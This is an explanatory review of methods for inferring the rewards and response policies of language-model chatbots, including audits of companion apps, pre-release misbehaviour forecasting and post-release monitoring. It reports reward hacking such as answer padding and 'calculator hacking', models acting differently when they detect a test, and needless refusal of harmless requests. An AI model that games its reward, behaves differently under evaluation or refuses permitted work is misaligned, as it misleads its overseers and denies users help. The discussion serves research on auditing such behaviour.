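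Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different inferred rewards can perform about equally well. They saved the 70M model's inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight versions that classified about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because they think it reflects the variability of human preferences. But the versions come from successive stages of one fit to the same data, so they may differ only because the fitting stopped at different points.

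### Bayesian IRL and a shrinking posterior

Bou and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by taking one completion from each model for every prompt. Their models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and the true reward was again a toxicity classifier. They also inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so an auditor could see how uncertain the inference was.

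Bayesian IRL starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rewards the analyst considers plausible before seeing any data. Bou and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers with which the language model represents a text internally. Their prior centres every weight on zero. They then assumed that the trained model's completion is the preferred one in each pair with probability

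P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ₁ − φ₀)))

Here θ is the list of weights, φ₁ and φ₀ are the internal representations of the trained and baseline completions, and α is a fixed constant. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If α is 1 and the trained model's completion has a reward 1 point higher than the baseline's, the probability is 73%. Combining the prior with the probabilities for all pairs gives the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after seeing the data.

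For Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 75.2% of pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 77.3%. With a helpfulness reward in place of the toxicity reward, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%, respectively.

On a set of high-risk prompts, the models wrote toxic completions only 12% to 26% of the time before training, so in most such pairs neither completion was toxic. Even a perfect detector that only separated toxic from non-toxic text, and chose at random on the rest, would reach about 63% at best. The inferred reward must therefore also use finer differences in toxicity or side effects of the training, such as a change in style. It still tracks toxicity to a large extent. When Bou and colleagues scored single texts with the 1B model's reward, it ranked a toxic text as more toxic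 than a non-toxic one 83% of the time.

They fitted the posterior in five rounds, each with a new fifth of the data, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's overall spread by the log-determinant of its covariance, which was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single round. They interpret this as a systematic reduction in non-identifiability. Pairwise accuracy barely differed, at 75.2% for five rounds and 76.0% for one.

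Working in rounds cannot reduce ambiguity by itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five parts or all at once. The difference comes from having more data if the single-round version used only a fifth of the data, or from the approximation to the posterior if it used all of it. The change is also smaller than it looks, because the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from about 0.95 to about 0.80, assuming one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation.

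A narrower posterior also doesn't show whether the developer used a reward that the analyst's assumptions exclude. Suppose a developer rewards questions after distressed messages and penalises them just as strongly after calm ones, but the analyst's only feature is whether a reply is a question, regardless of the message it answers. (Bou and colleagues' reward likewise depends only on the completion.) The analyst collects pairs of replies, half of them to distressed messages, in which one model asked a question and the other gave advice. The trained model supplies the question half the time, so the posterior for the weight on questions centres on zero. With α at 1, its standard deviation is about 0.2 after 100 pairs and 0.02 after 10,000. The analyst therefore becomes more certain that questions had no effect on the reward, which is wrong for both kinds of message.

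Their set-up also excludes the ambiguity about long-run value that makes a turn-level reward unidentifiable, because a one-reply episode has no next state whose value could explain the choice. The spread of the posterior mostly reflects how well the data determine each weight under these assumptions, and it doesn't measure how many other rewards would fit under different ones.

### Planted cues and retraining

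Bou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty in the inferred reward could help an auditor detect shortcuts. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to distinguish the resulting completions from those for prompts without the keywords. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward about 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the inferred reward 0.86 to 0.88.

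The variance did well, but probably not because of anything it revealed about the model's objective. When the reward is a weighted sum and the posterior treats each weight separately, the variance of a text's reward is

Var R = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

where φᵢ is the text's value on feature i and σᵢ² is the posterior variance of that feature's weight. Bou and colleagues centred each feature on its average in the training texts, so any text far from that average gets a high variance. They report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data, and the formula makes a strong correlation almost inevitable. That distance, which needs no inferred reward, might have detected the keywords about as well, but they don't compare the two.

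The test is also more about unusual prompts than learned shortcuts. To test for shortcuts more directly, researchers could add a flaw to the true reward, such as a bonus for a certain word, train a model on the flawed reward, and check whether the method finds the bonus.

In the retraining test, the baseline Llama-3.2-1B trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When trained on the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

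This failure was not apparent from the accuracy figures, since one round of inference did as well on existing pairs as five. Those pairs contain ordinary completions, but training pushes the model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the pairs. A small error in the inferred reward can therefore ruin retraining while barely affecting accuracy on the pairs. Retraining can reveal errors that classification misses, although the later rounds' success shows only that their rewards produced similar behaviour.

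### Why two models can reveal a reward

A comparison between a trained model and its baseline has a firmer basis than the word "preferred" suggests. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the mathematics of RLHF to show what the comparison measures. Take one prompt, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the baseline model gives reply y. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

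Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second grows as the model moves away from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that counts. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for R turns the quantity to maximise into

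β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so training that reaches the maximum produces π*. The equation for R then gives each reply's reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The only unknowns are the scale β and the term β log Z, which is the same for every reply to one prompt but can differ between prompts.

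Suppose a baseline model answers distress with a question 75% of the time, comfort 20% and advice 5%. After training, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. With β at 1, the log-ratios of the new shares to the old are −0.22 for a question, 0.41 for comfort and 0.69 for advice. The developer therefore rewarded advice 0.92 points more than questions, although the trained model asks questions six times as often as it gives advice. An analyst who had only the trained model's log and used γ = 0 would infer a reward 1.79 points higher for questions than for advice. This correctly describes the trained model's effective reward, but not the reward the developer used to train it.

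With real text, it is impractical to compute Z by adding up the probabilities of every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also contains several baseline replies to the same prompt. In the example, suppose the set contains one question and one piece of advice. The odds that the advice came from the trained model are (0.10 × 0.75) to (0.60 × 0.05), or 2.5 to 1. The logarithm of 2.5, which is 0.92, is the difference in reward between the two replies. Z cancels because both replies answer the same prompt.

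With one baseline reply per prompt, the formula for these odds is the Bradley–Terry model that Bou and colleagues used. Their likelihood gives the probability that a particular completion came from the trained model, so it makes sense even if neither model has preferences.

The derivation assumes that training reached the maximum of its objective. If the developer stopped early, the log-ratio describes the change training had made by then, which may differ from the change it would have made at the maximum. Side effects of training also appear in the log-ratio as if the developer had rewarded them. Because β sets the scale, an analyst who doesn't know β can compare the sizes of two reward differences within one model but can't express either in the developer's units.

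### How closely the contrastive method recovered the reward

Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five reward models, using each to train a version of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They then fitted a 98-million-parameter network to 50,000 sets of replies, each with one reply from the trained model and four from the baseline.

Their abstract gives a correlation of 0.89 with the true rewards, and in the introduction they claim at least 0.89 in every case. But their results show 0.89 for the best of the five and 0.81 for the worst. These are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rewards put the replies in the same order. The inferred and true rewards also agreed on which of two replies was better in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. This check is more relevant if both replies answer the same prompt, because the derivation doesn't determine how replies to different prompts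 compare.

They also retrained the baseline on the inferred rewards. The table shows how this compared with other ways of copying the trained model. GPT-4 judged which of two models had written the better reply, so a win rate of 50% means it rated the two models equal in quality overall.

| Method | KL divergence from the trained model | True reward | Win rate against the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
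| Baseline, unchanged | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's replies | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| The trained model itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the inferred reward recovered 94% of the gain in true reward but removed only about half of the KL divergence. The retrained model scored nearly as well on the true reward without writing the same replies. Beigi and colleagues call divergences of this size minimal, but even the unchanged baseline had a divergence of only 0.046.

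Direct preference optimisation did better on all three measures. It trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward network. Here the preferred replies came from the trained model and the rejected ones from the baseline. An analyst who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour would have no reason to infer a reward first. Beigi and colleagues accept this, but argue that a separate reward is useful because they can analyse its parts.

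The researchers infer the reward to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, for example by padding its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the inferred reward into many features, only a few of which are active for any one reply. The researchers then supply known examples of hacking and flag the features that raise the reward unusually strongly on those examples. For the length flaw, they flagged 22 features, which represent habits such as restating a point or adding needless caveats.

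According to the abstract, the method identifies hacking features with over 90% precision, meaning that over 90% of the features it flags are genuine. The introduction gives the same figure for hacked outputs instead of features. The detailed results don't include a precision figure for either. For outputs, the area under the precision–recall curve is 0.78 to 0.84, which is roughly the precision averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A strict threshold could well reach 90% precision, but it would miss some hacked outputs, and the paper doesn't report that threshold or the share missed.

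Changing the reward gave better evidence that the features matter. One trained model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. After Beigi and colleagues trained it further with a penalty on the flagged features, it refused 8.2% of them, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The flagged features probably contributed to the needless refusals. But the researchers already needed examples of hacking to find these features, about 100 to 500 by their estimate, so the method may miss a flaw that nobody has anticipated.

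### Values inferred in a maze

Other researchers have inferred values in tasks narrow enough that they know which choices are good, although they don't know the model's reward. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate a 9×9 maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, choosing one of four moves at each step. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts.

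The method gave each situation in the maze a value, which was a weighted sum of the model's internal activations in that situation. A move's probability was proportional to the exponential of the value of the situation it led to. The method is called one-step IRL because it compares only the immediate results of the four moves. The values depend only on the situation, which suits a maze better than a conversation.

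The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, in situations held out from the fit. When the researchers forced the model to answer without reasoning, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of its moves. Guessing at random among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. But the answers without reasoning strongly favoured some moves, so always naming the most common one would be right more than 25% of the time, and may do as well as the fitted values.

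Okcu and colleagues had no true reward for comparison, so they checked the method against a planner that computes the shortest route. In a separate experiment with a four-room maze, they fitted the values once to the model's own moves and once to the planner's. Test accuracy was 45.4% for the model's moves and 96.0% for the planner's. The method can therefore recover a consistent preference from these activations when the moves follow one. The lower accuracy on the model's own moves could mean that the model doesn't choose by comparing the values of the next situations, or that it does so with large errors.

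The paper's main measure, the belief–action gap, is the inferred value the model gives up by choosing its move instead of the best one, given an estimate of where it believes it is. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. But Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values to the moves made before and after reasoning, and the values fitted to the later moves predicted those moves better, which could explain part of the fall. They describe the result as an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function.

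### Values inferred from polite speech

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied a choice closer to conversation. Someone has baked a cake, and a taster privately gives it one to five stars. The language model chooses what the taster will say from four descriptions, such as "amazing", and their negations.

Their analysis uses an existing model of how people choose polite words. It assigns each option a total value

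U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

Informativeness is the log probability that a listener would infer the true rating from the words. Kindness is the rating the listener would expect after hearing them. Self-presentation measures how well the words convey the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The probability of each option rises exponentially with U, much as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

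Suppose a cake deserves one star. Hearing "terrible" would lead the listener to give one star a probability of 0.8 and to expect 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" would lead to a probability of 0.3 and an average of 2.4 stars. Ignoring self-presentation, the value of each answer is the natural log of that probability times the weight on informativeness, plus the expected stars times the weight on kindness. With weights of 0.6 on informativeness and 0.4 on kindness, "terrible" has a value of 0.35 and "not amazing" 0.24. With equal weights of 0.5, the values are 0.49 and 0.60, so "not amazing" becomes the preferred answer. Murthy and colleagues infer a posterior over the weights from many such choices.

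The researchers had no true weights for the language models either, so they checked the estimates in other ways. When they told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to make someone feel good, the estimated weights moved in the expected direction. They moved further than the weights fitted to people given the same instructions in an earlier study. This supports the interpretation of the weights, because the estimates changed with the goal the researchers set.

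The fitted weights also predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Almost any fitted model should beat random weights, so this is a weak test. A table of how often each model chose each option for each rating would have been a harder baseline to beat, as it was for IRL on the companion chats.

Murthy and colleagues also followed eight open-model configurations through preference training with a known reward model or known preference data. Most of the change in the inferred weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or training method did. What a developer rewarded may therefore poorly predict the values inferred from the finished model. However, the experiment can't be used to check whether the inferred weights are accurate, because the known rewards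 score whole replies and don't weight informativeness and kindness separately.

### What a deployed chatbot's log lacks

The three methods tested against a known reward all rely on examples from a model before and after training, but a Replika log contains only replies from after training. To generate baseline replies to the same messages, an outsider would need the model Replika's developers started from, as well as the system prompt and stored memories that came with each message. Companies seldom release the earlier version of a commercial model, and an outsider may not know which model an app uses.

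The maze study requires internal activations, which are available for open-weight models but not for models behind a company's interface. The study of polite speech requires only answers, so it works on commercial models. Every model answers the same prepared questions, which makes the study a form of scripted audit. Ordinary conversation logs don't record what a candid reply would have been, and the chatbot's replies aren't limited to eight phrases as they are in the study.

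Two logs of the same app, from before and after an update, might serve as a partial substitute. For each state, an analyst could divide each reply type's new share by its old share and take the log. If questions after distress fell from 60% to 40% of replies while advice rose from 10% to 20%, the result for advice would be 1.10 higher than the result for questions. This difference would describe a reward only if the company had trained the new model from the old one with a KL penalty and had changed nothing else that affects the replies. Otherwise it only restates the difference between the two response policies.

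None of the tests against a known reward involved a conversation. The models completed a prompt or gave a single reply, so researchers didn't have to estimate how users would react or choose a discount factor. The results therefore provide little evidence about the rewards that Chu and colleagues' method would infer from many turns of dialogue. For a closer test, researchers could assign a known reward to each of the method's 35 combinations of state and reply, train a small open model on it in conversations with simulated users, and fit maximum causal entropy IRL to the resulting log. They could then compare each inferred reward with the true one, and the inferred policy with the model's actual reply shares.

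## Predicting behaviour outside the logged conversations

An analyst can use an estimated response policy in four ways. The least demanding is to summarise the log, for example by reporting how often GPT-4.1 answered internal distress with advice. The second is to predict similar conversations, which IRL does about as well as smoothed counts. The third is to predict what the chatbot would do after a change, such as a new system prompt or a different group of users, which also requires assuming that something stays the same. The fourth is to simulate conversations that never took place, which requires a model of the users as well.

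Chu and colleagues suggest using their policies to monitor chatbots after release and to simulate counterfactuals. Monitoring mostly means summarising new logs, but counterfactual simulation depends on the strongest assumptions.

### Simulating a different chatbot

A simulation starts with a user state, draws a reply from the policy, draws the next state from the transition model, and repeats. It produces a sequence of categories (such as distress, question, distress, advice, calm) rather than text. In a counterfactual simulation, the analyst changes the policy and checks how the sequences differ.

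The invented two-state chatbot asks distressed users a question 60% of the time, and in the long run 22% of its users' messages are distressed. Distressed users stay distressed with probability 0.7 after a question and 0.4 after advice. Raising the share of questions to 90% in the simulation increases the predicted share of distressed messages to 27%. A developer might conclude that questions prolong distress.

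That conclusion assumes that the replies caused the difference between 0.7 and 0.4, but the difference could come from which messages the chatbot answered with questions. Suppose 56% of distressed messages are long and the rest are short. Users who write long messages stay distressed with probability 0.8 whatever the chatbot replies, and users who write short ones with probability 0.3. If 80% of the chatbot's questions follow long messages, but only 20% of its advice does, the rates in the log will be exactly 0.7 and 0.4. Asking more questions would then leave the share of distressed messages at 22%.

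More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, because the state doesn't record message length. The analyst would need to add to the state everything that affects both the reply and the user's reaction, or randomize the replies in an experiment. For the companion apps, simulation would also require character settings and stored memories, which the donated transcripts lack.

### When the users change

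A reward can predict a driver's turns at an unrecorded intersection better than a record of past turns can, as long as the driver still wants the same thing and knows the roads.

If a chatbot serves users who react differently from those in the logs, the forecast of its behaviour depends on which of the rewards that fit the logs equally well the analyst picked. In the earlier invented example, if the chatbot served people who found questions calming, it would ask distressed users a question 60% of the time under one such reward and 35% under another. Under the reward selected by a very weak L2 penalty, the rate is 63%.

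The general formula shows where these differences come from. Let P be the transition model for the logged users and P′ the one for the new users. Take any reward that fits the log, with its free number v(s) for each state. An agent with that reward would treat the new users as if its reward were

log π(a|s) + γ Σ [P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The second term disappears when P′ equals P, so we can't infer v from the log. When the users change, v affects the forecast, and nothing in the log limits its size. Suppose the probability that a distressed user stays distressed after a question falls from 0.70 to 0.69, and nothing else changes. If v(D) is 200 and v(C) is 0, the predicted share of questions falls from 60% to 16%.

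Few people would find that reward function plausible, as it assigns about 73 to asking a distressed user a question and 127 to giving advice. An analyst can exclude it by limiting the size of rewards, but the limit then determines how wrong the forecast can be.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general version for rewards that can also depend on the next state. For all three standard planners, if the new transition model differs at all from the old one, rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect the next state.

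They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 point for each of these outcomes. Another could subtract 1 point for landing directly to the right and give 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right, and the second reward now penalises the move that the first one encourages.

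A chatbot with fixed weights may not adapt to its users' reactions. If it doesn't, the policy table gives a better forecast than the inferred reward. The chatbot will keep asking distressed users questions 60% of the time, provided that their messages resemble the logged ones in the features that the state omits, whereas a reward-based forecast would wrongly predict an adjustment.

### A new system prompt or model version

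A new system prompt, such as an instruction to stop giving advice, can change the chatbot's behaviour, and therefore its effective reward, even if the users stay the same. A new model version can do the same. Neither the old policy nor the old reward contains information about the change.

The analyst could assume that behaviour stays the same, and this assumption can be hard to improve on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a more direct method used at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts and checked them against conversations after release.

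In 11 of the 20 categories, these forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming no change, but they weren't more accurate on average. Many rates had barely moved since GPT-5.2. The method was more useful when behaviour changed. Across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right 54% of the time on the same categories.

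The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a search tool superficially, as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the deployed product, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users said mattered less. The researchers estimate that reproducing the product perfectly would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

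For a companion app, a researcher could use this approach to measure behaviour under a new prompt directly instead of predicting it from a transferred reward. They would take logged conversations, generate new replies under the new prompt, label them, and count the replies in each state. The result would cover only the next reply, because the researcher wouldn't know how users would have answered it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were estimating the rate of misbehaviour across ChatGPT, not a change over weeks with one companion.

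An outsider would also need conversations to start from, and Chu and colleagues don't release the raw transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

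That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change in how often a chatbot asks questions. WildChat conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the history that builds up with a companion chatbot.

### States with few turns

A forecast can fail even when nothing has changed, because the log contains too few examples of the situation. For states with fewer than about 20 turns, the entries in Chu and colleagues' policy table mostly reflect the method's default of equal probabilities.

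If every category of reply gets the same probability by default, the prediction depends on how the analyst divides up the replies. With seven categories, "other" gets 14%. In one robustness check, Chu and colleagues split "other" into four categories, making ten in all. Those four would together get 40%, although the chatbot's behaviour hadn't changed.

This affected one of Chu and colleagues' five firmest results. In the original analysis, GPT-4.1's share of "other" replies to external distress was 9 points lower in emotional-support conversations than in casual ones. After the split, it was 17 points lower. They attribute the larger difference to the default, which carried more weight in a row with little data.

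A simulation can spread an error in a rarely logged state to other states. If users seldom express beliefs in the log, the simulated chatbot will respond to beliefs almost at random, and the transition model will then predict user reactions to replies that the real chatbot hardly ever gives. An analyst could keep simulations out of states with too few logged turns, or run them with several different defaults for those states and discard any conclusion that changes.

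### Harmful replies that the log doesn't contain

Some of the replies that matter most for safety are rare enough to be missing from a log. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in a fraction p of its replies to internal distress. The probability of seeing no such reply in n independent turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

Chu and colleagues' corpus has 1,282 messages labelled as internal distress. If a search of the replies found none that encouraged self-harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%. At that rate, a million such messages would produce about 2,300 harmful replies. The messages come from three systems, so the upper limit for any one system would be higher.

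The bound rises further when turns cluster in conversations or when the annotator misses cases. The table uses an illustrative case in which the messages come from 200 conversations of equal length.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,282 turns are independent and every case is detected | 0.23% |
| Turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3 | 0.61% |
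| All turns are independent, but the annotator detects only 30% of cases | 0.78% |
| Each conversation is entirely harmful or entirely harmless | 1.5% |

A 30% detection rate is realistic for a difficult category, since Gemini found about that share of boundary, pushback and referral replies. The codebook also has no category for encouraging self-harm, so an annotator would have to label such a reply as validation, belief agreement, advice or "other". The fitted policy would look the same whether the log contained a few of these replies or none, and someone would have to search the text to find them.

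IRL doesn't lower the bound, because the probability it assigns to replies that never occurred comes from the penalty and the rest of the model rather than from evidence about rare replies. Larger samples do lower it. Sheahan and Carroll note that with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A scripted test can create rare situations on purpose. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in only 69 of the messages that Moore and colleagues studied. A tester could send a chatbot a thousand such messages in an afternoon. This would give an estimate of how often the chatbot responds badly to them, but not of how often real users write anything like them.

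### Chatbots that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a scripted test if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

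A model that can distinguish a test from real use may still act the same in both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. So behaviour can differ between tests and real use, but the size of the difference has to be measured for each model.

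*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. A scripted audit could therefore make a companion app look safer or more dangerous than it is.

This favours logs for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, because they record replies to people who wanted a conversation. Williams and colleagues found that real conversation openings prompted signs of evaluation awareness about as often as live traffic did, and far less often than traditional tests. That result doesn't show how much models' replies change when they suspect a test. The GPT-4.1 log is slightly less natural than the others because it comes from a study, but the model was talking to real people, under a minimal system prompt meant to bring out its default behaviour.

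A model would also be suspicious of some messages in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the task from cues in the test environment. A model might doubt any sudden, extreme disclosure, whoever sends it. If real users send similar messages, a test that includes them is still representative. Cues that appear only in tests, such as an odd system prompt or an identical message with no history, distort the result.

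### Comparing logs, scripts and simulated users

Simulated users are a middle option between logs and scripts. A language model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the conversation can run for many turns and reach situations that logs seldom contain. The researcher controls who the user is, so Replika and GPT-4.1 can be tested with the same users even though their real users differ. But the transition model then describes the simulator's reactions rather than real people's, and a simulated grieving user may accept advice more readily than a real one.

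Sheahan and Carroll ranked language models by how often an OpenAI model found something wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, which were openings of real conversations. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic multi-turn conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

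This agreement is surprisingly close for such different conversations, but it is only between overall rankings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly detect common failures, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, and that Petri's overall score may be less informative about rare, severe behaviour than its scenarios suggest. Two chatbots could also have the same overall score and very different response policies, for example if one asked grieving users questions and the other gave them advice.

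The methods are most useful together. An analyst can use logs to find which situations are common and how the chatbot usually replies, then use scripts and simulated users to produce more examples of the rare situations. To estimate how often harm occurs in a rare situation, the analyst can multiply the share of real messages that involve it by the rate of harmful replies in tests of it, as long as the test messages resemble the real ones.

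### Monitoring a chatbot after release

Chu and colleagues recommend tracking how a chatbot treats vulnerable users over time, because an average from the first week doesn't show whether the chatbot has disengaged by the fourth. This is the more practical of their two proposals because it needs only the response policy. The ambiguity of the reward doesn't matter, and a monitor can detect a change without identifying its cause.

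Detecting a change in the policy between two periods takes a lot of data. Suppose the share of questions after internal distress falls from 40% to 30%. An analyst needs about 350 independent turns in that state from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the state is as common as in Chu and colleagues' corpus, that means about 6,500 user messages per period. The GPT-4.1 study collected roughly 1,800 a week.

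A monitor would also raise many false alarms. Testing all 35 combinations of state and reply every week means 1,820 tests a year, and about 91 would look significant by chance at the 5% level. Choosing a few combinations in advance, such as questions after distress, would reduce this number, but real, harmless variation could still trigger alarms. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it, although updates to system prompts during those periods complicate the comparison.

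The labels have to stay comparable over time too. If the annotating model's developer updates it, the chatbot's policy may suddenly appear to change even if it hasn't. Relabelling a fixed set of old conversations with each new version would show whether the labelling has changed. The analyst also needs a steady supply of logs, which a company could provide far more easily than volunteers could.

### Planting a known policy

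Researchers could test the whole procedure by giving a chatbot a known policy and checking whether the method recovers it. This would be easier than training a model on a known reward, because a system prompt can control what kind of reply the chatbot gives. Chu and colleagues don't report such a test.

A model may not reliably follow percentages in instructions such as "ask a question 60% of the time". A small program could instead identify the user's state, draw a kind of reply from the planted policy, and instruct the model to write that kind of reply. The researchers would give the analyst only the finished conversations, not the program's choices. People would also have to check that the model followed its instructions.

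The comparison should separate estimation error from labelling error by fitting IRL once to the program's own record of states and replies, which tests only the estimation, and once to Gemini's labels, which also tests the labelling. If the planted policy used boundary, pushback or referral in 20% of replies, and Gemini again found only about 30% of them, these responses would make up about 6% of the labelled log, plus any false alarms. Both IRL and simple counting would reproduce that figure, so we would probably learn more about the labels than about IRL, except in states with few turns.

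Planted policies could also check for some of the problems that arose in the real data:

- Researchers could keep the policy constant for four weeks while the chatbot accumulates memories. Any drift in the estimate, beyond chance, would be an artefact of the labels or the method.
- They could give half of the conversations one policy and half another, then check whether the analyst notices that the average describes neither.
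- They could plant a harmful-looking but safe marker in 0.2% of replies and see whether it turns up in a sample of realistic size.

A further version would test forecasts. One program would draw replies from a fixed table and another would plan ahead using a known reward, but both would be set up to behave identically towards a first group of users. The analyst would fit the method to each program's log from the first group, then predict how that program would treat a second group that reacts differently. Because the two logs would have the same statistical pattern, the method would have to make essentially the same forecast for both programs. If the programs then behaved differently, at least one forecast would be wrong.

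Random replies would also solve the problem with counterfactual simulation. The program's choice would depend only on the message's state, so differences in what users did next would be effects of the replies. Answering people in crisis at random would be unethical, so the researchers would need simulated users or volunteers discussing minor troubles. Chu and colleagues have published their code, prompts and settings, so another team could run the same procedure on the planted logs.
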